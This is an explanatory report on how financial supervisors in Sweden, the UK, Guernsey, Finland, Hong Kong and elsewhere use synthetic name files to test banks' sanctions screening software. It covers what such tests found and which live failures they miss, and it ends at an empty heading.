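# Regulator-built synthetic test data for evaluating deployed AI

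## How a regulator-built synthetic test works

In a regulator-built test, a supervisor or its contractor sets the cases for a firm's software and marks the results. The firm runs the cases through its own system and returns whatever the system flagged. The cases are synthetic test data, which are artificial records whose makers know the right answer to each. Financial supervisors have used such tests for years on sanctions screening, which compares customers and payments with official lists of people and organisations whose assets a bank must freeze. The earliest example in the *Thematic Review* by AML Analytics, a company that builds these tests for many regulators, dates from 2014 and covers 30 institutions under the South African Reserve Bank. More recently, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has built artificial payments for trying out transaction monitoring, which searches customers'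 payments for patterns that suggest money laundering.

### Why a regulator constructs the cases

A firm's record on real customers gives a supervisor almost no evidence of how well its sanctions screening works, because firms rarely find a true match. In the FCA's *Sanctions systems and controls in our firms* (2026), 70% of the firms that filed financial crime returns used automated screening and 81% screened their customers repeatedly. Of these firms, 95% had found no true match among their clients since 2022, and 98% had found none among the payments they screened. A firm with that record may have no sanctioned clients, or it may have some and miss them, and a supervisor can't tell which from its alerts.

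The Central Bank of the UAE (CBUAE) screened real customers itself instead of using synthetic data. For its *Thematic Review on Compliance with Screening Against UAE Local List* (2026), it collected about 15 million customer records from all the banks it licenses, compared them with a national list of 290 names, and recorded 15 matches, two of which the country's sanctions office had ruled false. It then checked that the banks had found the same parties and frozen their accounts. This provides evidence about real customers, which no constructed test can. But the CBUAE searched for similar spellings, so both it and the bank could have missed a customer registered under a sufficiently different name. Thirteen true matches across a whole banking sector are also far too few to compare the banks' software.

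Money laundering data is also incompletely labelled. A bank knows which payments it reported as suspicious, but its records don't distinguish unnoticed laundering from ordinary business. The records are confidential too. *Synthetic Data and Anti-Money Laundering Project Report* (Gosland, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), an FCA research note, points to the legal and ethical risks of testing on customer data and the difficulty of anonymising it fully without removing the patterns that matter.

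Hong Kong's banking supervisor, the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), found that banks varied in how often and how intensively they tested their own sanctions screening systems. Most banks told it that effectiveness was among the harder things to test because it required dummy data. Both points appear in *Feedback from Thematic Reviews of AIs' Sanctions Screening Systems* (2018), where "AIs" means authorised institutions, or banks. If two banks each picked their own test names, even careful results would not be comparable, because one bank might have picked easier names. Giving every bank the same test file avoids this problem.

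Two KPMG consultants, writing for the trade body UK Finance in March 2023, described the FCA's screening test, which it began rolling out in 2022, as an alternative to interviews and document reviews, which are slow and hard to do at scale. Their main reservation was that a uniform test doesn't account for what a particular firm does, so a supervisor who takes the score at face value may draw the wrong conclusion. The point is fair, although KPMG has an interest in making it because it advises firms on such tests.

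### From the test file to the feedback

Sweden's financial supervisor, Finansinspektionen, gives the fullest official account of the procedure in *In-depth analysis of banks' systems for sanctions screening* (2024). A supervisor first decides what to test. Finansinspektionen picked 19 banks to represent the Swedish sector by size and line of business, hired an outside firm for the technical work, and tested only automated screening against the UN and EU lists. Jersey's supervisor, the JFSC, had earlier tested 23 firms on three questions, listed in its *Feedback from sanctions thematic questionnaire and screening systems examinations*: whether an exact name raises an alert, whether an altered name does, and whether the firm can manage the number of false positives. The Jersey test did not cover the accuracy of firms' customer data or how staff assessed alerts.

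The next step is to create the test file. The Swedish file held 5,000 names from the two lists. The test covered control data (names written exactly as they appear on the official list) and manipulated data (names altered on purpose). The *Thematic review concerning sanctions screening* (2026) by Finland's supervisor, the FIN-FSA, gives examples of alterations, such as a missing letter, a letter replaced by another, or a changed date of birth. Finansinspektionen also added the identifier codes of seven sanctioned banks, as well as 200 people and firms that were on no list, to measure how often the systems raised false alerts.

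The make-up of the test file determines how much each list counts toward the overall score. Only nine names in the Finnish file came from Finland's own asset-freezing list, so a system could miss all nine and lose very little of its overall score. The Finnish supervisor caught this by breaking down the results by list.

The format of the test data can affect a firm's results. Screening systems take in data in different layouts, so AML Analytics agrees a format with each firm and has it try a small sample file before the full one. Even so, four of the lowest-scoring Swedish banks, all users of the same product, disputed their results. Their system could screen a name only after the bank had registered it as a customer, and the test file did not separate first names from last names as registration required. Finansinspektionen replied that storing customer data in a different structure from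 the official lists creates its own risks. The banks may screen properly registered customers better than the test suggested, but they may still miss matches in daily work because of the difference in structure.

The firm runs the file in a test environment, a copy of its system that is separate from the one handling real customers. FIN-FSA required these copies to mimic the live system, with the settings in force at the time. The supervisor relies on the firm to do this. One Swedish bank ran the test with extra lists switched on, and its system raised alerts on more than half of the names that should have passed.

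The firm then returns the alerts, and the tester compares them with the answer key. Each Swedish bank received its own results, while the public saw only anonymous figures. A second test may follow to check whether firms have met the targets the regulator set after the first.

### Three ways of making the cases

*Synthetic Data* (Jordon, Houssiau and colleagues, 2022), an explainer commissioned by the Royal Society, defines synthetic data as data generated by a purpose-built mathematical model or algorithm. Supervisors use the term more loosely, for anything artificial with a known answer. They need the property that the explainer calls "ground truth", and there are three main ways to get it. Each raises a different doubt about whether the test is independent of the firm.

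Tests of sanctions screening usually use real entries from the official list, with some names left unchanged and others altered. The list establishes who each person is, so the tester only has to judge which altered names a good system should still match. AML Analytics gives the example of changing Johnathan Jones to John Jones, which a bank with many customers called John Jones might reasonably prefer not to flag. The test is independent in the sense that neither the firm nor its vendor picks the names or the changes. In the UK, the data came from the government's own sanctions office, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *Future approach to enforcement*. Elsewhere, a contractor often supplies the data and may also sell tests to the firms. The supplier of the Swedish test sells corresponding tests to financial institutions by subscription, and 75 institutions in several countries had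 subscriptions in April 2024. Subscribers can practise, so they could tune to the test, which means changing a system so that it scores better on a known test without an equal gain in real use.

Money launderers appear on no list, so experts **write scenarios by hand**, describing what laundering looks like and planting examples in the data. They work from typologies, which are recognised patterns of criminal behaviour. The FCA's project included splitting payments to stay below a reporting threshold, moving money quickly through several accounts, and sending it through a circle of intermediaries back to where it started. The team varied each pattern so that a system could not find them all with one fixed rule. In a related method, simulation, experts write rules of behaviour for imaginary account holders and a program runs them. With both methods, the answer is "known" only in the sense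 that an expert decided it, so the test's independence depends on where the expert comes from. The FCA's partners included Plenitude, a consultancy, and Napier AI, which has its own detection products. That seems sensible for an innovation event, which is what the FCA built the data for. For a test with consequences, a supervisor would want the scenario writers to have no product under examination.

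**Sampling from a model fitted to real data.** A program learns the statistical properties of real records and generates artificial records that share them. Gosland and colleagues started with bank data that the provider had already anonymised, added their hand-written typologies, and fitted a model called AIM (Adaptive and Iterative Mechanism), which adds controlled randomness to protect privacy. This method surrounds the planted criminals with realistic ordinary customers, but it makes the labels less reliable. If the source data contained laundering that nobody had spotted, the model may reproduce traces of it labelled "innocent", and a system that correctly flags those traces will be marked wrong. The regulator is also not wholly independent of the industry, because the data reflects the customers and recording practices of the bank that supplied it.

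### Thresholds, and what the scores measure

A screening system rarely insists on an exact match. It calculates how similar two names are and raises an alert when the similarity reaches a threshold. A simple measure counts edits, meaning the single letters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one name into the other (computer scientists call this the Levenshtein distance). Define

similarity = 1 − (number of edits ÷ length of the listed name)

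and suppose that the listed name is "Mohammed", with eight letters, and the threshold 0.85. "Mohamed" lacks one "m", so it scores 1 − 1/8 = 0.875 and raises an alert. "Muhamad" needs three edits, scores 1 − 3/8 = 0.625, and passes unnoticed, although it is a common spelling of the same name. Lowering the threshold to 0.60 would catch it, along with some others:

| Customer's name | Edits | Similarity | Alert at 0.85 | Alert at 0.60 | Same name as "Mohammed"? |
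|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mohammed | 0 | 1.000 | yes | yes | yes |
| Mohamed | 1 | 0.875 | yes | yes | yes |
| Muhamad | 3 | 0.625 | no | yes | yes |
| Mr Mohammed | 3 | 0.625 | no | yes | yes |
| Mohannad | 3 | 0.625 | no | yes | no |

"Mohannad" is a different name, but the formula cannot distinguish it from "Muhamad". The "Mr" adds three edits, counting the space, and the FCA found that titles pushed match scores below the alert threshold in some firms' systems. The score also depends on the length of the name. One wrong letter in a full name of twenty characters leaves a similarity of 0.95, which just meets the stricter of the two thresholds (90% and 95%) that the CBUAE used on full names. Commercial products add other rules, such as matching names that sound alike, but a firm still has to choose a threshold.

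Testers measure the outcome by detection rate and precision. The detection rate is the share of true cases, meaning those that should raise an alert, that the system flags. Supervisors call it effectiveness, and statisticians call it recall. Precision is the share of alerts that point to a true case, and the rest are false alerts. At 0.85 the system in the table finds two of the four true cases, a detection rate of 50%, with a precision of 100%. At 0.60 it finds all four, but precision drops to 80%. The two ratios are easy to confuse in published results. Finansinspektionen gives the share of listed names that a system found, while the FCA's wording describes the share of alerts that were correct.

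Any bank faces a trade-off between detection rate and false alerts, and HKMA expects banks to keep tuning their systems to reduce false positives without losing effectiveness. But precision on a test file is a very poor guide to precision in use, because sanctioned names make up a far larger share of the file than of the customer base. For example, a system might find 90% of sanctioned names and wrongly flag 5% of the others. On a file of 5,000 sanctioned names and 200 others, it would raise 4,500 true alerts and 10 false ones, a precision of 99.8%. On 15 million customers, 13 of them sanctioned, it would raise about 12 true alerts and 750,000 false ones.

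The share of innocent names that a system flags is the more useful figure, but 200 innocent names give only a coarse estimate of it. One extra alert raises the rate by half a percentage point, equivalent to 75,000 more alerts to review across 15 million customers.

Many screening systems are rule-based matchers like the one above. Others use machine learning to work out from examples how much weight to give each clue. A test of outputs applies equally to both, since the tester needs only the cases and the alerts. With a rule-based matcher, an engineer can see from the formula why "Muhamad" failed and predict which other spellings will also fail, but this may not be possible with a learned model, and the tester then knows only about the cases in the file. In *Regulatory feedback and updates* (2026), slides on its latest screening review, HKMA accordingly asks for explainable and transparent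 logic under the heading of AI adoption, as well as for testing by independent parties with expertise.

Any system's score measures its performance on artificial cases in a copy of the firm's software. Finansinspektionen drew no conclusions about actual sanctions breaches from its results. Jordon and colleagues advise developers to ultimately evaluate any tool meant for the real world on real data, but this is difficult when there are almost no real positives. The test's usefulness therefore depends heavily on fidelity, meaning how closely synthetic data reproduce the features of real data that matter for the test. If a bank's system finds 95 of every 100 altered names in the regulator's file, it may find a different share of the sanctioned people who actually come to the bank, under spellings that they or a clerk chose.

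## What regulators found when they tested sanctions screening

Supervisors in Europe, Asia and the Gulf have published findings from tests of this kind. They broadly agree that most systems recognise a sanctioned name when it is spelled exactly as on the official list, but many miss it after a small change in spelling. Few supervisors published scores. Sweden's published the most detail for its 2024 test, including averages, medians, ranges and an objection from four of the banks.

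### Sweden's test of 19 banks

All 19 banks received the same 5,000 listed names. Some ran more than one system, so Finansinspektionen tested 21 systems that screen customers. It tested only 18 that screen payments, because four banks had no automated payment screening. The table gives the percentage of listed names that the systems found.

| | Customers, exact names | Customers, manipulated names | Payments, exact names | Payments, manipulated names |
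|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 86.3 | 63.9 | 96.1 | 88.4 |
| Median | 99.3 | 73.4 | 98.2 | 92.4 |
| Average for people | 82.9 | 64.0 | 95.6 | 88.6 |
| Average for companies and other organisations | 98.4 | 63.5 | 98.1 | 87.5 |
| Average weighted by each bank's number of customers | 91.9 | 74.2 | 97.2 | 90.6 |

In customer screening, the median detection rate for exact names was far above the average, so a minority of very weak systems pulled the average down. Eleven banks found between 99.31% and 99.96% of the exact names, and no bank found them all. Results varied much more for manipulated names. The best system found 96.1% of them, while the worst found 5.0%, which makes it little more than an exact-match search.

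Payment screening results were better, except at one bank that found 57.8% of exact names and 30.0% of manipulated ones. Without that bank, the averages rise to 98.4% for exact names and 91.8% for manipulated ones. Another bank found 99.5% of exact names but only 75.6% of manipulated ones, so a supervisor who tested only exact names would have ranked it among the best.

Larger banks generally did better than smaller ones, which is why the weighted averages in the last row are higher. Finansinspektionen suggested that larger banks have more money for compliance, and warned that sanctioned parties might therefore be more likely to move funds through small and mid-size banks. The weighted averages describe the screening a typical customer passes through, but a sanctioned person can look for the bank with the weakest screening, however few customers it has.

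The systems also did worse on the UN's list than on the EU's. For exact names in customer screening, they found 78.0% of the UN's entries and 87.8% of the EU's. Probably either some systems lacked part of the UN list, or the list has more names of a kind they couldn't process. A strict threshold can't explain the difference, because an exact copy of a name gets a perfect similarity score, which passes any threshold. Finansinspektionen advised banks to make sure their systems pick up changes to both lists.

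#### False alerts

One of Finansinspektionen's two measures of the burden on staff was the number of alerts per hit, since a system may raise several alerts for one listed name and someone has to review each one. Customer screening systems raised an average of 4.0 alerts per hit for exact names and 7.1 for manipulated names. The medians were 4.0 and 4.1, so a few systems account for most of the increase, including one that raised almost 50 alerts for each manipulated name it found. For payments, Finansinspektionen gives averages of 6.4 and 5.9 in a table but 5.6 and 5.1 in its text, and does not explain the difference.

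It then ran the 200 unlisted names, which should have raised no alerts. On average, customer screening systems flagged 4.9% of them and payment systems flagged 6.0%. The customer average includes the bank that had left extra lists switched on and flagged 51.5%. If that average weights all 21 systems equally, the other 20 flagged about 2.6%, or roughly five names each.

A bank can usually reduce false alerts by accepting more misses, but some banks did badly on both. The bank with the lowest detection rate in payments also had false alerts equal to 39.6% of its hits, compared with an average of 9.3%. Its threshold alone can't explain this, because a very strict threshold would have produced few false alerts and a very loose one would have found more names. This bank could probably improve detection without giving its staff more work.

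#### Seven bank codes

Every bank has a unique Business Identifier Code, which is used to route international payments. The test included the codes of five North Korean banks, one Libyan bank and one Russian bank. Payment systems found only 72.2% of the codes on average, or about five of the seven, even though this should have been the easiest part of the test because codes have no variant spellings. Three systems found none and two found one.

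If all 18 payment systems took this part of the test, an average of 72.2% means 91 hits out of a possible 126. The five weakest systems found only two of these, so the other thirteen must have found 89 of their 91 codes. Most systems, then, evidently screened for the codes, while a few did not. Finansinspektionen noted that some of the seven banks are outside SWIFT, the main network for international payment messages, which lowers the risk of accidental payments to them. It still expects banks to have controls against such payments.

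### The dispute over the file's format

In customer screening, the four banks that disputed their results found on average 55.5% of exact names and 27.8% of manipulated ones. They called the results unfair because the product they all used required first and last names to be separated when registering customers, and the test file did not separate them.

As the banks argue, something other than poor matching could explain their scores. If a name never got through registration, the software never compared it with the list, so the lack of an alert doesn't show how well the software matches names. Real customers enter their first and last names separately, so they wouldn't cause this problem.

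The published averages offer some support for a format problem. Companies have no first names to separate, and in customer screening the systems found 98.4% of exact company names but only 82.9% of exact personal names. The difference was much smaller in payments, where a name usually arrives as a single line of text. However, these averages cover every bank in the test. Separate results for people and companies at the four banks would be much better evidence, because a format problem should barely have affected their company scores.

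Finansinspektionen replied that storing customer data in a different structure from the official lists is itself a risk. This applies to daily operation as well as to the test. For example, if a list gives a person's name in three parts and a clerk enters the middle part as the surname, the software may compare the wrong parts and miss the match, even though the clerk filled in every box.

The supervisor's answer shows that a difference in structure can cause real misses. It doesn't show how often this happens, and 55.5% is not an estimate of the four banks' detection rate for properly registered customers. Finansinspektionen doesn't describe rerunning the test on the same names with first and last names in separate columns, which would distinguish the two explanations. If the four banks' scores rose to the level of the others, the original file was the main cause of the low scores, whereas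 if they stayed low, the cause was the matching itself.

The main Swedish finding holds even if the banks are entirely right. Assuming each of the four banks accounts for one of the 21 systems, removing those systems raises the average for exact names from 86.3% to about 93.5%, which closes most of the gap with payment screening. The average for manipulated names rises only from 63.9% to about 72.4%. That is still about 21 percentage points below the average for exact names and 16 points below the figure for manipulated names in payment screening.

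Guernsey's financial supervisor encountered a similar problem and treated it as a finding about the systems. The *2021 Thematic Review* (Herquin, Smith and Hodgson, 2022) reported that some systems screen accurately only when data is in a strict format or includes certain information. It commended firms that made staff enter this information before opening an account, produced a nightly report showing which customers' records the system could not screen, and had another way of checking incomplete records.

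### Results elsewhere

Guernsey is the only other place covered here that has published comparable detection rates. It tested 21 firms, mostly banks, with 5,000 exact names, 5,000 manipulated names and 100 "clean" names that appeared on no list. The banks in the test handled over 99% of the island's payments. By comparison, the 19 banks in the Swedish sample held about half of that country's 40.9 million customer relationships.

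Herquin and colleagues said the clean names helped test efficiency and guard against "cheating", since without them a firm could get a perfect detection rate by setting its system to flag everything. The firms' customer screening found 96% of exact names and 84% of manipulated ones, while their payment screening found 97% and 94%, respectively.

These figures are higher than Sweden's, but they don't show that Guernsey's firms have better systems, because the manipulated names may have been easier. Guernsey made only one change to each name. The presenters illustrated the changes with their own names, and the similarity formula from the previous section shows how much the type of change matters:

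| Listed name | Test name | Change | Similarity | Alert at 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wade Hodgson | Wade Hodson | letter removed | 0.92 | yes |
| Nick Herquin | Mick Herquin | letter replaced | 0.92 | yes |
| Darren Michael Smith | Darren Smith | word removed | 0.60 | no |

A system that relied on this formula would do well on a file of missing letters but badly on a file of missing words. Commercial products often have a separate rule for missing words, but a bank may not have switched it on. Finansinspektionen does not report the mix of changes in its file. It is therefore fair to compare banks' scores on manipulated names when they received the same file, but these scores are a poor way to compare countries.

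Latvijas Banka's *Guidelines for establishing and maintaining effective sanctions screening system* (2024) list about forty possible changes, such as swapping the day and month of a birth date, joining two words with a hyphen, or hitting the wrong key. Latvia's central bank wrote the guidelines after testing 45 screening systems, four of them manual, at 22 institutions in 2023. Without giving scores, it judged most of the automated systems effective overall but found deficiencies at every institution.

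Latvijas Banka also required at least one alert to have a sufficient link to the sanctioned party being tested before it counted the name as found. A loose system may flag a test name because it resembles somebody else on the list. Counting that alert as a hit would give the system credit for an accidental match, which staff reviewing the alert might well dismiss.

Finland's supervisor, FIN-FSA, tested 17 banks and payment companies in 2025 and published the number of firms that did well or badly, without percentages. Four firms' systems detected exact names poorly. For manipulated names, FIN-FSA considered the results good at seven firms in customer screening and five in payment screening. It did not say what score it considered good, so readers can't compare its judgement with the Swedish figures.

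Eight of the Finnish firms had a customer or payment system that found names on the national asset-freezing list poorly or not at all. The nine test names from this list are too few to estimate a detection rate accurately, but enough to show when a system lacks the list. If misses were independent, a system that normally finds 90% of names would miss all nine by chance about once in a billion tests. FIN-FSA counted "poorly" and "not at all" together, so it is unclear how many firms lacked the list altogether. In response, it required all firms to include the list in their screening.

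In June 2017, Hong Kong's HKMA tested banks it had chosen for their risk and payment volume. Chan (2017), in *Sanctions Screening*, reported that most performed within expectations on exact names. Results on manipulated names were less consistent, and a few banks fell below expectations. HKMA published no scores but told banks that some might face a second test.

McGlynn (2018), in *Seminar on Thematic Review of AIs' Sanctions Screening Systems*, explained that HKMA also wanted to know whether each system performed as the bank expected. This is useful alongside a score because a bank that predicts its misses may have chosen a strict threshold and put other controls in place, whereas a bank that is surprised by them has not understood its own software. HKMA's follow-up, *Thematic Review of Sanctions Screening Systems*, appeared in March 2026. HKMA's slides on it list what banks should do,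 such as matching the frequency of their tests to their risk and promptly fixing faults, but again give no scores.

The UAE's central bank (CBUAE) tested 30 institutions in September 2020. Its *Sanctions Screening Testing Thematic Review* (2021) gives a global benchmark for each part of the test but no results for the 30 institutions. CBUAE found that some firms had aimed for a high detection rate and ignored the number of false alerts. It warned that staff with too many alerts may overlook the true matches among them. If a supervisor published only detection rates, these firms would look like the best in the market.

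### What the FCA's 90% and 75% measure

The FCA's figures, published in May 2026, are similar to the Swedish ones, at 90% for exact names and 75% for names with small differences, such as minor spelling variations. AML Analytics' *Sanctions Screening Regulatory Requirements in 2026* cites the FCA figures, along with findings from Gibraltar and the UAE's capital markets regulator, as evidence of the same weakness in all three places. AML Analytics sells screening tests, so it has an interest in this conclusion.

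The FCA's figures, however, are percentages "of alerts raised during testing" that identified the right party. A listed name that raises no alert is not part of that calculation, however many such names there are. Read literally, the figures are a kind of precision, while Sweden's are detection rates. Two imaginary firms show how far apart these can be:

| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulated names in the test file | 100 | 100 |
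| Alerts raised | 40 | 120 |
| Alerts that identified the right party, one per name | 30 | 90 |
| Share of alerts that were correct | 75% | 75% |
| Detection rate | 30% | 90% |

Both firms would match the FCA's figure of 75%, although Firm A misses seven in ten of the sanctioned names and Firm B misses one in ten.

The FCA may instead have meant 90% and 75% as detection rates. It introduces both figures as evidence of how well firms identified sanctioned parties. It also writes of names that "did not generate a successful alert", which could mean that it expected one alert per test name and counted the successes.

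The Swedish results also cast doubt on the literal reading, though they don't rule it out. The average customer screening system in Sweden raised four alerts for each exact name it found. If only one of the four pointed to the right party, 25% of the alerts would be correct, far below 90%. But the other three might be further entries for the same person, in which case all four would be correct.

The FCA's published findings don't settle the question. They don't include a figure labelled as a detection rate, the number of test names or a list of the spelling changes. They also don't give the number of firms in the screening test. The "over 150" firms that the FCA mentions are all those whose sanctions controls it has assessed since February 2022. The two percentages combine results from the whole testing programme, during which performance improved, so they may understate how well firms do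 now.

Until the FCA publishes the denominator, nobody can say whether British firms did better or worse than Swedish ones. The fall from 90% to 75% is also ambiguous. If the figures are detection rates, firms missed more names when the spelling changed. If they are shares of alerts, a larger proportion of alerts pointed to the wrong party, and the number of missed names could have risen or fallen.

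### The faults behind the missed names

The tests are more reliable when they identify particular faults. The tester knows which names should have raised an alert, so it can sort the missed ones by type and look for a cause. These findings don't depend much on how realistic the test file is. If a system skips every one-word name in the test, it will skip them among real customers too, provided the test environment has the same settings as the live system.

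#### Names that the software changes or skips

The FCA found several faults in how systems prepare names before comparing them. Some firms removed titles from some entries but not others, or merged the title into the name. Suffixes and other honorifics lowered match scores, as "Mr" did in the "Mohammed" example. A bank could fix this by treating titles separately, without lowering its threshold for everything else.

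Other systems excluded one-word names, or names containing digits, by default. A designer might do this to reduce false alerts, since a single common name resembles many customers' names. But many people in Indonesia and Afghanistan have only one name, and some companies and military units have numbers in theirs. Very long names also caused trouble because they exceeded the system's character limit. Some of these names failed without raising an alert, and others needed manual handling.

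An overall score can hide faults like these. If one-word names make up half a percent of a test file, a system that misses all of them can still score 99.5%. Several of the Swedish banks that found over 99% of exact names may have had a gap of this kind, and a system with that gap would miss any sanctioned person with a one-word name. Firms need a list of the missed names, sorted by type, at least as much as they need the score.

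#### Missing and altered lists

Some systems apparently did not screen certain data at all, such as the Finnish national list and the Swedish bank codes. The FCA traced other gaps to the companies that supply lists to banks. It found late updates to their copies of the official lists, and errors and omissions caused by poor data and by transfers between systems. Some firms or their vendors had deliberately left out categories of names, and some of these firms could not show that senior managers had approved the decision or recently reviewed it.

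Latvijas Banka describes a subtler case involving aliases. Official lists may label an alias "weak" if it is so broad that screening for it would produce many false alerts, so a bank can have good reasons to exclude it. In this case, a vendor used its own labels and reclassified some officially "strong" aliases as weak. The bank didn't know this, so when it excluded weak aliases, it also stopped screening for names that the authorities considered reliable identifiers.

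HKMA reported in 2018 that a few banks in Hong Kong did not know whether their screening systems covered certain lists. A test that includes names from every required list quickly shows which ones are missing, and the fix may be as simple as switching a list on.

#### Settings and versions

The same software can give different results at different banks. In Sweden, Finansinspektionen found differences between banks that used the same system, and attributed part of them to the banks' own thresholds and settings, where small changes can have large effects. According to AML Analytics, Gibraltar's gambling regulator likewise found that one technology produced "materially different results" depending on its configuration. Still, the four Swedish banks that disputed the test shared a product, which suggests that the product or its data format contributed to their low scores.

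This limits what a bank can learn from another bank's score or a vendor's. A product that finds the names under one customer's settings may miss them under another's.

Screening failures can have ordinary causes, as Jersey's test of 23 firms shows. The JFSC made formal findings against only four firms. One was running an old version of its screening tool, which failed to flag people the firm expected it to flag. Another had not used fuzzy matching, which catches approximate spellings. The other two each had an out-of-date tool that missed a name their second tool flagged. The JFSC expected upgrades to solve the problem at all three firms with old software.

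#### Reliance on vendors

Supervisors repeatedly found firms that could not explain their own results. In several of the FCA's cases, a firm had to ask its vendor why a type of name had raised no alert. CBUAE found that some firms used products "out of the box" and knew little about their settings. Some institutions it tested could not explain the risks of leaving out vessel names, bank codes or aliases.

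The HKMA found that banks generally understood their systems better when an external vendor had validated them. This may be because a bank that asks for validation gets an explanation of how its system performs, which a maintenance contract doesn't have to provide.

Only Finland's review compares the scores of firms that outsource the maintenance of their screening systems with those of firms that do it themselves. More than half of the firms had outsourced it, and they had lower detection rates on both exact and manipulated names. FIN-FSA did not publish the size of the gap or adjust for differences between the two groups. Smaller firms are probably more likely to outsource, and smaller banks in Sweden generally did worse, so firm size may explain part of the gap.

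## Failures in live operation that the screening tests do not reach

A bank can freeze a sanctioned person's money only if the customer's record or payment reaches the screening software, and the software has the current list and recognises the name. Staff then have to judge the alert correctly and block the account before the money leaves. A file of test names checks whether the software recognises names and whether the copy of the system being tested has the right lists loaded. In its 2026 findings, the FCA identified causes of suspected breaches throughout this process. Problems with screening and alert management were the most common, but it also listed weak checks on customers, poor handling of frozen assets and breaches of the licences that let a sanctioned person make certain payments.

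### Why breach reports give no failure rate

The FCA publishes no count of breaches by cause, so we can't tell what share of them a name test could have prevented. Even a full count of reports wouldn't show this, because a firm can report only the breaches it has found.

Breaches caused by mishandled alerts are also easier to find than those caused by missed names, because a mishandled alert leaves a record that an auditor can reread and a missed name leaves no alert. Suppose that each causes 100 breaches, and that firms later discover 60 of those from mishandled alerts but only 10 of those from missed names. Mishandled alerts would then account for six in every seven reported breaches, although they caused only half of all breaches. This may partly explain why alert handling is prominent in the FCA's account.

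Firms don't report everything they find, either. In its February 2025 threat assessment for financial services, the Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation (OFSI), the Treasury unit that enforces UK financial sanctions, judged it likely that some firms had not disclosed all their suspected breaches. It had some direct evidence for this. According to Linklaters' *OFSI reports on sanctions threats and evasion risks*, when one firm reported a suspected breach, other firms involved in it sometimes did not. Plenitude Consulting's *OFSI Publishes Cryptoasset Sanctions Threat Assessment* (2025) reports that OFSI later went further, saying it was "almost certain" of under-reporting since August 2022.

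Reports also arrive late. Of the breaches that firms reported to the FCA in 2025, 35% concerned activity from earlier years, and firms took an average of 116 days to report a potential breach after identifying it. The number of reports fell between 2023 and 2025, which could mean fewer breaches or fewer discoveries. Nobody knows how many payments sanctioned people attempted, so the failure rate can't be calculated. For these reasons, the reports are very poor evidence of how often a kind of failure happens, although they are good evidence that it does happen.

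### Weak matching

Some of the FCA's anonymous case studies describe the faults that the tests look for. One retail bank processed payments for a sanctioned person because its rules on similar sounds and spellings didn't recognise legitimate variants of the name. A wholesale bank missed the names of ships linked to a sanctioned person because its filter raised an alert only if the name had a prefix or a particular format. A test would show this second fault only if the file included ships' names written in the plain form that people use in payment messages.

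OFSI's *Imposition of Monetary Penalty* (2026) describes a case in much more detail. On 6 February 2023, a sanctioned person used a British passport to open an account at Halifax, part of Bank of Scotland. The name on the passport differed from the UK sanctions list in four ways: one changed letter and one extra letter in the forename, no middle name, and one changed letter in the surname. The letter changes were common in transliterating Russian into English, but the screening system raised no alert. A test file with names of this kind would probably have exposed the weakness. Guernsey's file had nothing as difficult, because each name in it had only one change.

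The bank also screened for politically exposed persons, meaning people whose public roles call for extra checks, using a commercial list that included the passport's spelling. That system raised an alert on 7 February. Staff began their review on 20 February and found that the customer was under sanctions, but someone misread the information and concluded that both the UK and the EU had lifted them, when only the EU had. The account stayed open until 24 February.

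Of the £76,000 paid into the account, £75,000 arrived between 20 and 24 February, when the bank already had the information it needed. The first payment came on 8 February, so either better name matching or a correct and immediate review of the alert would have stopped all the payments. A good score on a name test is therefore valuable, but a bank can still let money through when the right answer is on a staff member's screen. OFSI fined the bank £160,000, and its *Sanctions compliance in practice* (2026) states for other firms that OFSI looks at how well controls operate, as well as whether they exist.

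### Gaps that appear only in the live system

At another wholesale bank, a data feed between two internal systems failed, and a set of transactions went unscreened for an extended period. Routine monitoring didn't detect the failure, and the bank discovered it only in a later internal review. The bank could have scored very well on a regulator's test throughout that period, because the tester gives names directly to the screening software, bypassing the broken feed. A much simpler check might have caught the problem, such as comparing the number of payments the bank processes each day with the number it screens and investigating any difference.

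Some failures depend on the order of events. One retail bank screened a payment before sending it and found no match. The sender then came under UK sanctions, and shortly afterwards the payment bounced back. The return notice held too little information and staff handled it badly, so nobody screened the payment again, and the bank returned the money to the sender when it should have frozen it. An ordinary test file can't reproduce this failure because the test checks each name against one version of the list at one moment. A score from a working copy of the software also doesn't show what happens during an outage. At a third bank, an external screening system went down and thousands of payments queued without screening because the bank had no adequate fallback.

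Late list updates are more common. About two-thirds of the firms in the FCA's proactive work said they loaded a new list within a day of notification. In Finland, eight firms told FIN-FSA they updated their lists within 24 hours, and the supervisor considered even that a risk. EU sanctions apply as soon as the EU publishes them, and FIN-FSA thinks a sanctioned person is most likely to try to move money straight after the announcement. If a test file contains only long-standing entries, a bank that is a week behind can get the same score as one that updates every hour.

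Testers can bring some of these conditions into the file. Nicole Bossieux of FinCrime Dynamics, which sells such tests, describes two methods in the *FinCrime Dynamics newsletter*. The company submits newly listed names and reruns the batch to see whether the system has picked them up. It also replays defects from the client's own past files, such as hidden characters and unexpected empty fields. The second method would help with another problem the FCA found, that some firms' customer records had missing or placeholder birth dates. If a system uses birth dates to rule out namesakes, a placeholder could lead it to dismiss a true match that it would have caught in a complete test record.

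### Failures after the alert, and names that are not on the list

A name test counts an alert as a success, but in a live bank staff must then act on the alert, and the FCA describes several cases where this went wrong. One retail bank's system raised alerts about a newly sanctioned person, but the bank released transactions before anyone had restricted the account. At a wholesale bank, analysts under pressure to meet internal targets skipped a mandatory step and approved salary payments for work on ships with a sanctioned owner. Another retail bank correctly identified a customer whose assets it had to freeze, but staff put a marker on the account without cancelling the products attached to it, and a debit card payment and an internal transfer still went through.

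Over a quarter of firms told the FCA that they took three to five days on average to close an alert about a name. A bank can raise its detection rate, and so its test score, by loosening its threshold, but the same staff then have more alerts to close. If a bank's system flags 80% of sanctioned names and its staff handle 95% of those alerts correctly, the bank stops 76% of sanctioned customers. If a looser threshold raises the detection rate to 90% but the extra work lowers staff accuracy to 80%, the bank stops only 72%, despite its higher test score.

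Other breaches involve no listed name. Sanctions also apply to companies that a sanctioned person owns or controls, and the FCA found that firms struggled to trace owners through several layers of companies. In one case, a payments firm's customers were receiving card top-ups from sanctioned Russian banks through a series of payment processors. In another, a payment for controlled goods passed a wholesale bank's screening because a logistics company in a third country hid the Russian destination. The bank discovered this only when its transaction monitoring flagged a later payment between the same parties and staff searched the history. Even perfect name matching would have missed these payments, because the names in them belonged to intermediaries. A regulator could build similar cases, but they would test a bank's transaction monitoring and investigators, and would need to include whole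 payment histories.

### Starling Bank

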